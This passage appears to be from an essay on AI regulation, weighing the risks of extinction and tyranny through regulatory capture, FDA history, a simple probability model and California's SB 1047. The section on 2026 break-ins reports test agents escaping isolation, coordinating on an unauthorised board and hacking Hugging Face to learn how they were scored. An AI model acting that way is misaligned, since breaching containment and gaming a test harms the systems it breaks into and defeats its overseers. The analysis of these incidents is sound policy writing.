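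Carpenter also explains how a regulator can favour large companies without any lobbying. An official has more data on a firm that has submitted many products, so she is less uncertain about its next one and can reasonably approve it sooner. Carpenter and his colleagues found that this explanation fit the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) better than Stigler's theory did. An AI licensing office would know Google's record much better than a new company's, so if Carpenter is right, small firms would be at a disadvantage even with honest officials.

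Companies can also capture a regulator by weakening its rules, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture. People who fear extinction tend to worry about this version. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting in 2024 on Tabarrok's essay, thought that rules based on testing models and adding safeguards ran a high risk of it. He expected such rules to hold back everybody except the large companies that most needed holding back, and his disillusionment over this was part of why he left OpenAI. The same law could easily crush small companies, as Andreessen expects of captured rules, and spare big ones, as Kokotajlo expects.

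### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grew largely through wars and depressions. In a crisis people demand action, and officials take new powers. Afterwards they give up some of those powers but not all, so the next crisis starts from a higher level. Higgs compared this to a ratchet, a wheel that turns only one way. He attributed much of it to habit, because people who have lived with a control for some years stop thinking of it as an intrusion.

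Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to regulate wartime commerce, and President Roosevelt used it in peacetime, in 1933, to close the country's banks. Employers began withholding income tax from most Americans' wages in 1943 to help pay for the Second World War, and they still do. President Carter declared a national emergency over the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979. The hostages came home in 1981, but presidents were still renewing the emergency more than forty years later.

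These cases show that the ratchet exists, but not that it explains most of the growth of government. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest states in Europe.

A libertarian might imagine that an AI agent causes a month-long blackout, Congress sets up an agency that can inspect data centres and order companies to switch models off, and twenty years later the agency is deciding which tutoring programs a school may buy. Dean Ball, who in *Before Leviathan Wakes* defends a narrow state role in preventing catastrophes, thinks regulations pile up "like brush within a forest" and need an occasional controlled burn. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* draws on Higgs for a different worry, that innovation freezes while developers wait for the next decree. This is closer to Higgs's later work on investors who hold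 back because they don't know what the government will do to their property.

American transport is the best counterexample to the ratchet. Peltzman recounts in Lancieri and colleagues' collection that in 1971 he was on a White House committee that wanted to let trucks and railways compete more freely. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against this, and the Republican leader in the House, Gerald Ford, told the committee to drop it. By 1975 inflation was high, a bankrupt railway was costing the government billions, and Ford was president. He asked for a deregulation bill within 18 months, and within about five years every item from the 1971 plan was law. Congress later abolished both the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had regulated railways since 1887.

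But undoing bad transport rules took decades, even though voters could see what the rules were costing them. Voters would find it much harder to notice an AI product that nobody had been allowed to build. An expiry date in the original law may help a little. Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, renewed the powers repeatedly, and let three lapse in 2020.

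Higgs also gives libertarians a reason to want some AI rules. If governments grow most after disasters, a modest rule that prevents a disaster could also prevent the emergency powers that would follow it.

### The cost of delay

Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around 1960, mostly in Europe. American pharmacies were not selling it, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had held up the application under a law that had required manufacturers since 1938 to show that new drugs were safe. Congress responded to the birth defects in 1962 with a much stricter law. Manufacturers now also had to prove that a new drug worked, and they could no longer start selling it simply because the FDA had not objected by a deadline.

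Peltzman published the best-known study of the law's effects in 1973. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient had not been on the market before. He built a statistical model from the figures for 1948 to 1962, relating the number of new drugs each year to the recent size of the market. Using this model, he estimated that about 40 new drugs a year would have appeared after 1962 without the law, compared with the actual number of about 16.

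The law might still have succeeded if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman checked this by looking at how well new drugs kept their sales once doctors had tried them, and at what expert bodies thought of them. He found little sign that the drugs introduced before 1962 had been worse than the later ones. He weighed the value of the lost drugs against the money patients saved on ineffective ones, and concluded that the law hurt consumers about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

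Other researchers have challenged both parts of this. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, so the law can't be responsible for the whole decline. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. The number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain. On those figures, the American law did real damage, though less than Peltzman's comparison suggests.

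The FDA also re-examined the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had reviewed 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective. This suggests that patients before 1962 were wasting more money than Peltzman thought, though it doesn't refute him directly, because many of these products were combinations of older ingredients, which he hadn't counted.

The incentives behind such delays are easier to establish than the total harm the delays cause. An official who approves a harmful drug can expect a congressional hearing, but if she delays a good one, most of the patients who die waiting never learn that it could have saved them. The economist Andrei Shleifer, writing in the collection on Stigler, gives the example of the FDA's 2021 suspension of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine, which by his count followed seven cases of blood clotting in seven million doses. He expected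 the pause to cause tens of thousands of extra infections, and he blamed bad incentives rather than capture.

An AI regulator would probably have the same bias towards saying no. People would suffer if it delayed a system that could find new medicines, and few would know whom to blame. Some legal scholars doubt that regulation and innovation conflict this much. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the instinct to legislate is usually stronger than the case for it, but it also cites Anu Bradford's view that the supposed trade-off is a "false choice".

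AI differs from medicine in ways that weaken the comparison between them. In the AEI interview *Regulating AI*, the economist Bronwyn Howell points out that a medicine harms the people who take it, and that earlier science gives testers some idea of what an unsafe dose would be. AI regulators often wouldn't know which harms to look for, which makes their job harder, as libertarians would expect. But people can't decline the risk from someone else's AI model, so one of the best arguments against the FDA, that adults should be free to take their own chances with a drug, doesn't carry over to AI. The FDA can also withdraw a bad drug after it has hurt some patients, so patients as a group can survive the agency's mistakes, whether it approves a bad drug or delays a good one. Peltzman's method can't be used to decide what to do about a mistake that nobody survives.

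### Could regulation make extinction more likely?

Someone who thinks AI could kill everybody might accept all the arguments so far and still think regulation is worthwhile. Maxwell Tabarrok addresses that person in his essay *AI Regulation Is Unsafe*, where he argues that governments would probably increase the danger.

Tabarrok expects governments to neglect extinction risk, as they neglect public debt and climate change, because most of the victims would live outside any one country and the disaster would probably come after the next election. But governments have strong reasons to want better weapons. He writes that they regulated civilian nuclear power so tightly that the industry stagnated, while racing one another to build bombs. He expects them to restrict companies' AI models but exempt their own armies, which may be worse at safety than the companies. Regulation could then slow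 AI overall while speeding up the most dangerous uses relative to the rest.

Tabarrok also describes how Congress responded to warnings about extinction. At a 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Altman had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Other senators asked about royalties for local news media and for the country singer Garth Brooks. Tabarrok thinks safety campaigners could at best hope to match the environmentalists of the 1970s, whose great success, the National Environmental Policy Act, now has exemptions for oil and gas projects but not for solar or wind farms.

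Kokotajlo replied that Tabarrok hadn't engaged with the people he was criticising. He wrote that they know regulation often goes wrong but think a world without it is "even more doomed". When another commenter objected to this form of argument, Kokotajlo compared it to the case for operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery.

That commenter was Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who takes the risk of extinction seriously. He hadn't seen much writing by supporters of regulation about how capture could make extinction more likely. He also thought that people who believe humanity is nearly doomed should be especially careful. Their choices matter most if they are wrong, he argued, and in that case a drastic law could ruin a future that was going fairly well. A reader who knew many people in AI policy answered that nearly all of them had thought about the dangers of capture. Both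 could be right, because people may worry about a problem for years without publishing anything about it.

Kokotajlo also wanted something narrower than "more regulation". At a minimum, he wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems could do, what goals and limits those systems were supposed to have, and why anyone should believe they had them. A government could hardly use this disclosure rule to shut out competitors, though it might enforce the rule badly. He also thought a pause would be harder to corrupt than more elaborate rules. He can rebut Tabarrok only if an unregulated race is more dangerous than a badly regulated one, and commenters' estimates of those dangers varied widely.

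A reader called cousin_it raised another objection to the essay. He asked why we should trust companies that care about the next quarter's profit if governments can't handle extinction because they look only as far as the next election. Tabarrok answered with the example of a retiring farmer, who could exhaust the soil in his last season but won't, because the farm would then sell for less. The price of an asset reflects its future earnings, so its owner has a reason to look ahead that a politician at the end of her last term lacks. Cousin_it replied that by this reasoning democracy would be pointless, since every elected official would sell out to the highest bidder.

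The farmer example is a good answer to the claim that companies can't think beyond the next quarter. It is less helpful on the risk of extinction, because the farmer owns the soil he would ruin, whereas an AI developer doesn't own the people its model might kill.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a LessWrong essay, makes the case through four very short stories. It doesn't present them as predictions, but says that more than one of their patterns is likely to appear if heavy regulation passes.

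In the first story, Alice works on the safety team of an AI company. She suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities nobody has explored. A federal agency won't approve the model because it is slightly worse than the last one at recognising people with facial tattoos, and her manager tells her to work on that or lose her job. Congress wrote the rules before the technique that worries her existed. The essay compares this to the review boards that must approve medical and psychological research on human subjects, which many researchers accuse of obsessing over forms. The story is most convincing as an argument against rules that prescribe particular tests. It is less convincing against a law that requires a company to write and publish its own safety plan, although a company could treat that as a formality too.

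The second story is about rules that nobody can correct. A small group wants computing power for a harmless experiment on how models work inside. The agency repeatedly turns it down while approving huge requests from defence contractors and the biggest laboratories, whose paperwork fits the forms. One researcher complains that the agency exists to reduce the risk of extinction. His colleague replies that he is assuming the agency will pursue a goal just because people built it for that purpose, a mistake he would never make about an AI system. Alignment researchers should find this uncomfortable, because they spend their careers warning about the gap between what designers want and what they get. But the comparison is incomplete, because a legislature can amend or abolish an agency, as Congress did with the airline board, and nobody knows whether people could do the same to a misaligned superintelligence.

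In another story, Congress bans unlicensed powerful AI models, which eliminates useful open-source models and leaves three giant companies running most of the economy. The technologist Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, similarly calls the proposed solutions "themselves a risk factor for totalitarianism". He says he would change his mind if he came to believe that an AI model by itself could pose a real risk of extinction.

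In the most elaborate story, a hit film about AI killing everyone frightens the United States into shutting down its AI laboratories. Researchers move to India and Australia, and work continues in China and elsewhere. Within four years AI is back to its earlier level, but the leading developers now live in countries that care less about safety. The American safety research from those years is worthless because the systems it studied were too weak to be informative. The essay's author doubts that events would go exactly like this, but thinks something like it could happen if fear drives policy.

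The story depends on one country stopping alone, so it doesn't count against a halt that the other leading countries join and can verify. Politicians also use the fear of foreign rivals to oppose much milder rules, where the argument is weaker. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by dismantling its own safety oversight to win a race. He thinks national security calls for stronger rules. The legal scholar Peter Salib is sceptical of AI regulation in general, but in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025) he finds it puzzling that fellow sceptics who agree that AI could kill thousands or millions of people, and that this calls for narrow laws, keep opposing the narrow laws that legislators actually write.

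## What the disagreement turns on: comparing the two risks

Many people who argue about AI regulation fear both extinction and tyranny, but they can reach opposite conclusions about the same law because they estimate each danger differently.

### A model with three numbers

Let p be the chance that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Let a be the chance of lasting authoritarian rule if that doesn't happen, meaning that a repressive government uses well-behaved AI to make itself very hard to remove. Let v be the worth of life under that government, on a scale where extinction is 0 and a free future is 1. The value of a policy is then

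value = (1 − p)(1 − a + a·v).

The first bracket is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the second is the average value of the future if we avoid it. For someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is as bad as extinction, v is 0 and the formula gives the chance of a free future.

Drake Thomas, who takes part in discussions on LessWrong, suggested an example of someone who fears AI and should still oppose regulation. This person expects advanced AI in ten years, with a 90% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance of a utopia led by the head of a technology company. Regulation would delay the AI by another ten years and cut the chance of catastrophe to 80%. But if alignment then succeeded, there would be a 75% chance of an authoritarian dystopia. With v at 0, the two policies compare as follows:

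without regulation: 0.10 × 1 = 0.10
with regulation: 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05

Alignment succeeds twice as often under regulation, yet the chance of a good future falls from 10% to 5%.

The same formula gives the largest risk of authoritarian rule that a supporter of regulation can accept. Call the chance of catastrophe p₀ without regulation and p₁ with it, and assume for now that there is no risk of authoritarian rule unless the government regulates. Regulation is worthwhile only if

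a < (p₀ − p₁) / [(1 − p₁)(1 − v)].

For the person in Thomas's example, the limit is 0.10 / 0.20, or 50%. Someone who thinks regulation would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5% has a limit of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%.

| Catastrophe without regulation | Catastrophe with regulation | Tolerable a if v = 0 | Tolerable a if v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 40% | 67% | no limit |
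| 50% | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| 10% | 5% | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% |

Regulation halves the danger in every row except the first, but the optimists in the lower rows have more to lose and can accept only a much smaller risk of tyranny in exchange.

Setting v at 0.5 instead of 0 doubles every limit. It also reverses the answer in Thomas's example, where the value would now be 0.20 × (0.25 + 0.375) = 0.125 with regulation and 0.10 without it. No experiment on AI models could settle what v should be, and some people would put it below zero. One commenter on Tabarrok's essay, for example, wrote that he would prefer human extinction to a stagnant totalitarian state. If v is −1, the limits of 50% and 5.3% fall to 25% and 2.6%.

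### Allies at 10% and 80%

Richard Ngo wrote in the same discussion that people who put the chance of doom at 10% had until recently been natural allies of people who put it above 80%, but no longer were. He thought the regulation that the second group considers sufficient had a significant chance of itself causing an existential catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse at alignment than companies.

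The model shows why he might be right. Suppose a drastic law would halve the chance of catastrophe but create a 20% risk of permanent dictatorship, with v at 0. For someone who initially puts the chance of catastrophe at 80%, the law would raise the chance of a good future from 20% to 48%. For someone who starts at 10%, it would lower that chance from 90% to 76%. The two should therefore vote differently even though they agree about what the law does. Ngo's second worry widens the gap, because if governments are worse at alignment, the law might raise the chance of catastrophe.

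Daniel Kokotajlo asked Ngo which regulations he had in mind. A plausible candidate is the "maximal proposal" that Kokotajlo himself described elsewhere in the discussion. Under it, a single United Nations project would do all research on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work), and member countries would vote on each major training run. He hoped that a diverse group of countries watching the project would keep it honest. A person at 10% might worry more about one of those countries taking over the project.

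The commenter Orpheus16 thought people should choose allies by the policies they want, whatever they believe about extinction. That works well for mild laws. Even if a disclosure rule cut the chance of catastrophe only from 10% to 9%, it would be worthwhile as long as it created less than a 1.1% risk of dictatorship. Publishing safety plans seems unlikely to create even that much risk.

Assuming that tyranny is impossible without regulation also favors the libertarian side, because a company or a politician could use AI to seize power in an unregulated race. Kokotajlo supports some kinds of regulation partly because he thinks they would make totalitarianism less likely. So does Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer who says he has arguably lived under totalitarianism, and who supports a pause partly to gain time to deal with that danger. People who expect regulation to reduce the risk of tyranny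 can support it out of fear of both tyranny and catastrophe. Suppose the risk of authoritarian rule is 20% without a law and 10% with it. Then even if the law raised the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 20%, the chance of avoiding both would stay at 72% (0.8 × 0.9 without the law and 0.9 × 0.8 with it).

### The price of a year

The model leaves out the harm caused by delay. Some of the people who die each year might have lived if advanced AI had arrived sooner and improved medicine. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the discussion, cares a great deal about people alive now, including his family and friends, and feels little urge to sacrifice them for a slightly better chance that the species survives.

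Kokotajlo asked whether Barnett would then accept a one-year pause but not a ten-year one. Barnett was open to one year but unconvinced that the benefits would be large enough. He noted that about 0.7% of the world's population died each year before the Covid pandemic, so a one-year pause would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about that much. Kokotajlo agreed that 0.7% was the right threshold for people who mostly care about those alive today, and he expected a pause to exceed it easily. He guessed that a one-year pause at about the time AGI arrived would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points and provide about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Barnett put the chance of doom at not much more than 10%, so he found it hard to believe that any policy could reduce it by so much.

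In a world of 8 billion people, 0.7% is 56 million deaths. But counting all of them makes the strong assumption that AI would nearly eliminate death soon after it arrived. If AI would save only half of them, the reduction in risk needed to justify the pause is half as large. The reduction needed also depends on p, the probability of catastrophe, because people who die during the pause would have benefited from AI only if there had been no catastrophe. Even if AI would save all of them, someone who starts with p at 10% needs a reduction of about 0.63 percentage points, while someone who starts at 90% needs only 0.07.

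Many more people would die during a ten-year pause, about 6.8% at that rate. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% would therefore need the pause to lower it to about 3.5% to be worthwhile. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would accept a far smaller reduction, since the people who die during the delay are few compared with all those who might live later.

Barnett and Kokotajlo agreed on the downside of a year's delay but disagreed about its benefit. In Thomas's example, ten extra years reduce the danger by ten points, whereas Kokotajlo expects at least that much from one well-timed year. Timing matters because alignment researchers learn more from systems that resemble the dangerous ones. If a government forbids companies to *start* training giant models, its own researchers can't test their ideas on those models either. Companies could also improve their algorithms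 and buy more chips during the ban, then make a sudden leap when it ended. Letting companies train a model but requiring them to test it before release would avoid some of these problems, but the model could still escape during the tests.

### Stated probabilities of doom

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after a few months. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives by racing to build AI that improves itself. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior staff who choose their words carefully in public say the same in private.

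Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him on 9 September. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Many headlines reported this as 10%, which was his minimum. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable".

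Prospect's writer complains that interviewers treated these people as experts on extinction because they build AI. The complaint is reasonable, because although Hubinger knows a great deal about how his company's models misbehave, nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often works for the American military, calls such forecasts "prophecies" because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test. In 2025 he and his colleagues examined three ways AI might cause extinction: nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. They couldn't rule extinction out, but concluded that anyone attempting it would have to overcome major obstacles.

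Vermeer's criticism applies equally to people who confidently say the chance is close to zero. A system much more capable than its makers might also find a fourth method. But he is right that a figure like 10% can make a guess look like a measurement, so anyone who uses the model should try several values of p.

People also mean different things by the chance of doom. A commenter called Amalthea pointed out to Barnett that the relevant figure is the chance of doom *if somebody builds AGI*. If Barnett's 10% allowed for, say, a 50% chance that nobody builds it, that figure would be 20%. Estimates also depend on the period they cover, and Hubinger's covers only ten years.

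### An experiment in disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an eight-week project in 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about the risk from AI. The institute recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Most of the worried group were specialists in AI or its risks, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The participants read each other's arguments, debated them and revised their forecasts.

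The median worried participant first put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and finished at 20%. The median sceptic went from 0.1% to 0.12%. On their final estimates, if a policy halved the danger and v were 0, the worried participant could accept an 11% risk of permanent dictatorship and the sceptic about 0.06%, nearly 200 times less.

The two groups' views of the technology were closer than this suggests. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in most economically important mental work by 2100. Much of their disagreement was about speed. The sceptics expected change to come slowly enough for people to respond, and they also doubted that intelligence alone would give a machine much power over the physical world. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic saw about a 30% chance that AI would do very serious harm, such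 as a large fall in population or well-being, compared with about 40% for the median worried participant.

The organisers also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. The best crux that could be answered by 2030 was whether METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even that answer would probably close only a small part of the gap. The participants disagreed more about how hard alignment is and how much the absence of past extinctions should reassure anyone, and nobody will settle those questions by 2030.

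The institute has since checked some predictions from an earlier tournament it ran in 2022. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI specialists had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This should make people cautious about the sceptics' view of how fast AI will progress, but the institute found no clear link between accuracy on such short-term questions and beliefs about extinction.

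The 2024 study shows that two groups can remain far apart on p after weeks of careful argument, even without a dispute about the size of the state. It can't show what libertarians think, because the institute chose participants for their views on AI risk, not their politics.

### Why Ball and Cato have doubts

Dean Ball told Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that some form of superintelligence would very likely arrive within 20 years. But he doubts that it would be as powerful as safety researchers assume. In *2023*, an essay he published in 2026, he complains that they describe its powers vaguely and assume that it could do almost anything because it is superintelligent. He particularly rejects the idea that one system could transform the world, merely by existing, before people had time to influence what happened.

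Ball has several other reasons. Researchers have made more progress on alignment than many of them expected a decade ago. Useful knowledge is scattered, as Hayek argued, and much of it is private. A chipmaker, for example, will insist that its AI agents share nothing with its competitors, so no single system will know everything. Ball also thinks that extra intelligence is very, but not infinitely, valuable for solving practical problems. He makes an exception for biology, where he finds it plausible that AI could design a weapon capable of killing everyone, and he supports strong protections against that.

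Ball's critics answer that an AI system would only need to be better than the people opposing it, not all-powerful. This answers the complaint about hand-waving well, but leaves open how much better the system would have to be. Ball's point about scattered knowledge seems weaker, because a system could get much of that knowledge by breaking into computers. He admits in *Before Leviathan Wakes* that he can't prove AI won't kill everyone, and his exception for biology also makes it hard for him to set p at zero.

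Writers for the Cato Institute rely more on past experience with technology. In *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, Huddleston (2026) argues that people have found better ways to manage such worries than shutting down innovation. In *The AI Future*, Frazier (2026) wants governments to respect rights, adjust their rules as they learn, and avoid the extremes of doom and euphoria. In *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, Schlott (2026) is suspicious because everyone has suddenly become so passionate about the subject.

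Sudden passion about AI is a good reason to read a bill slowly, but it is very weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Humanity has survived every technology people feared in the past, which is better evidence and should somewhat lower estimates of the risk from AI. It shouldn't lower them very far, because nobody would be left to record an extinction, and no earlier technology could make plans.

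### Caplan's estimate of lasting totalitarianism

Libertarians who ask for evidence about extinction should also have to defend their estimate of the risk of tyranny. Bryan Caplan is one of the few who have given a number. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge during the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He repeated the figure in a blog post for Econlib (2008) and said this outcome was probably more likely than most people think.

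Caplan began with the fact that the worst regimes of the twentieth century didn't last. In a preview of the chapter for Econlib (2005), he noted that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, that China allowed fairly normal lives again after Mao, and that Hitler's rule lasted less than thirteen years. He asked whether these regimes ended by luck or because regimes like them can't endure.

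Caplan's answer was partly luck. Totalitarian leaders die, and their successors may not share their convictions. Subjects and officials can also see that people in freer countries live better. Technology could remove the first weakness by keeping a dictator alive much longer or helping him find loyal successors. A world government would remove the second because there would be no freer countries left. He therefore lowered his estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and raised it to 25% if a single world government emerged.

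Suppose, as a rough illustration, that his 5% is the risk of lasting authoritarian rule without regulation, and 25% the risk if the world sets up one government to control AI. With v at 0, the results for the two people from the start are

from 90% to 80%: 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 without it, and 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15 with it
from 10% to 5%: 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 without it, and 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.71 with it.

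Even on Caplan's numbers, the pessimist should accept a world government, though the optimist should refuse it. Caplan would presumably refuse, since he told 80,000 Hours that he doubted both that AI would bring extreme, rapid change and that it had a meaningful chance of going terribly.

His figures are as much guesswork as Hubinger's, and he said so. They also cover a thousand years and every possible cause, and he published them 14 years before ChatGPT. A commenter on Tabarrok's essay described a belief that the Soviet Union would have survived with the computers of 2020. Wei Dai thought this was speculation, because China still depends on markets and nobody seems to be trying to plan an economy with modern computers. But a government could use AI to watch its citizens without planning their economy, so his objection applies to only one of the ways AI might help a dictator.

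### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models. METR studied the agents' records and published a *Brief independent investigation* in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

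Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own that month. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that Claude models reached the internet from badly configured tests run by outside contractors, then got into real computer systems without permission. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took unauthorised actions online during a cybersecurity test.

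People who fear misaligned AI saw a similarity to the earlier case of an AI that drove a boat in circles to collect points. These agents were also pursuing a score, and they broke into another company to learn how to get it. Anthropic also admitted that it was creating new training environments faster than its checks could handle, and it stopped using some of them while it rebuilt the system. Futrelle (2026) concluded in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that people should be afraid and that governments should regulate aggressively.

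R Street Institute's *Containment Failure* (2026) treats the same events as ordinary security failures. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its public products use. The company's own analysis found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT would have made a breakout more than 100 times less likely, and that its current monitoring would have warned staff more than a day before the break-in. Staff also treated service outages during the test as minor faults when they should have stopped and looked for the cause. The paper calls for AI companies to hire more security specialists and build better barriers, and argues that new government bodies are unnecessary.

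Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was similarly calm. Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face's CEO Says We Doesn't Need* (2026) reports his view that existing laws against hacking are probably sufficient if governments enforce and adapt them. Adapting them could be difficult, because they usually punish people who intend to break in, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this break-in.

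Many people who aren't libertarians also blamed the humans. The Los Angeles Times column argues that the companies encouraged the behaviour and then stopped paying attention. Klonick (2026) warns in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It* that self-serving hype pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes. Breakthrough Journal's writers see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but add that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own.

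R Street is probably right that better security would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that doesn't explain why hundreds of agents tried to get out. A company that runs millions of agents might also find a hundredfold reduction too small, particularly if later agents are better at finding security gaps.

How much the incidents should change p depends on how surprising they would be if alignment were fairly easy. Suppose such break-ins are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, an estimate of 1% should rise to about 2%, one of 10% to 18%, and one of 80% to 89%. R Street's author would say that careless testing produces break-ins in either world, in which case the estimates should hardly change. Even people who accept the factor of two would remain about as divided over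 a drastic law as they were before July.

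## Licences and approval before release

Under prior approval, the developer of an AI model has to show an authority that the model is safe enough before releasing it. The authority can permit the release, refuse it or attach conditions. A threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training, determines which models the law covers. Most other products can be sold without anyone's permission, and a court or regulator gets involved only if they hurt somebody. With prior approval, a model stays off the market if the evidence about its safety is unclear. Rights-based libertarians object most to this rule, and many people in the existential-risk community support prior approval because of it.

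At a 2023 Senate hearing, Sam Altman suggested a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for a federal licensing body that September. People soon called the idea "an FDA for AI".

The FDA comparison is more helpful on procedure than on evidence because, as Bronwyn Howell points out, AI regulators often wouldn't know which harms to look for. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* cites her in opposing the FDA model. Aircraft approval is also a discouraging precedent. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) notes that federal safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while companies often develop AI models in months.

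American licensing laws also face a constitutional problem. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they publish, and some judges have treated computer code as speech. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) concludes that an approval system could keep dangerous models off the market, but that legislators would have to write it carefully for courts to uphold it.

### California's SB 1047

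SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, came closer to becoming law than any federal licensing plan. It would have placed duties on developers before training and again before release, but it would not have required a licence. Developers would have judged their own models, and the state could have sued them if they judged badly.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing power to train, as well as some expensive modifications of those models. Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely and promptly, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and what it would do if it found them.

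Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially help to cause a "critical harm", and withhold it if the risk was unreasonable. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, also lists yearly audits and a duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The definition of critical harm set a high bar. It included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, so the definition covered misaligned AI as well as misuse. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would have fallen far short of this threshold, since nobody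 died and nobody has reported losses close to $500 million.

California's attorney general would have enforced the law and could have asked a court to stop a violation. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, he could also have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat.

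Legislators weakened the bill a good deal, moving it a long way from licensing towards ordinary liability. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between June and August 2024 alone. An early draft from the California Legislature required a developer to decide before training a model whether it could rule out dangerous abilities, which the draft called a "positive safety determination". Legislators later added the $100 million test, which exempted cheaper models. In August, after Anthropic asked for changes, they dropped a planned state office for frontier models and the criminal penalties for false statements to it. They also stopped the attorney general from seeking fines before any harm or imminent threat, and asked developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.

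The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk. Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and so did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li. Dean Ball was an early and persistent critic. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

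Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting or handled sensitive data, and would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

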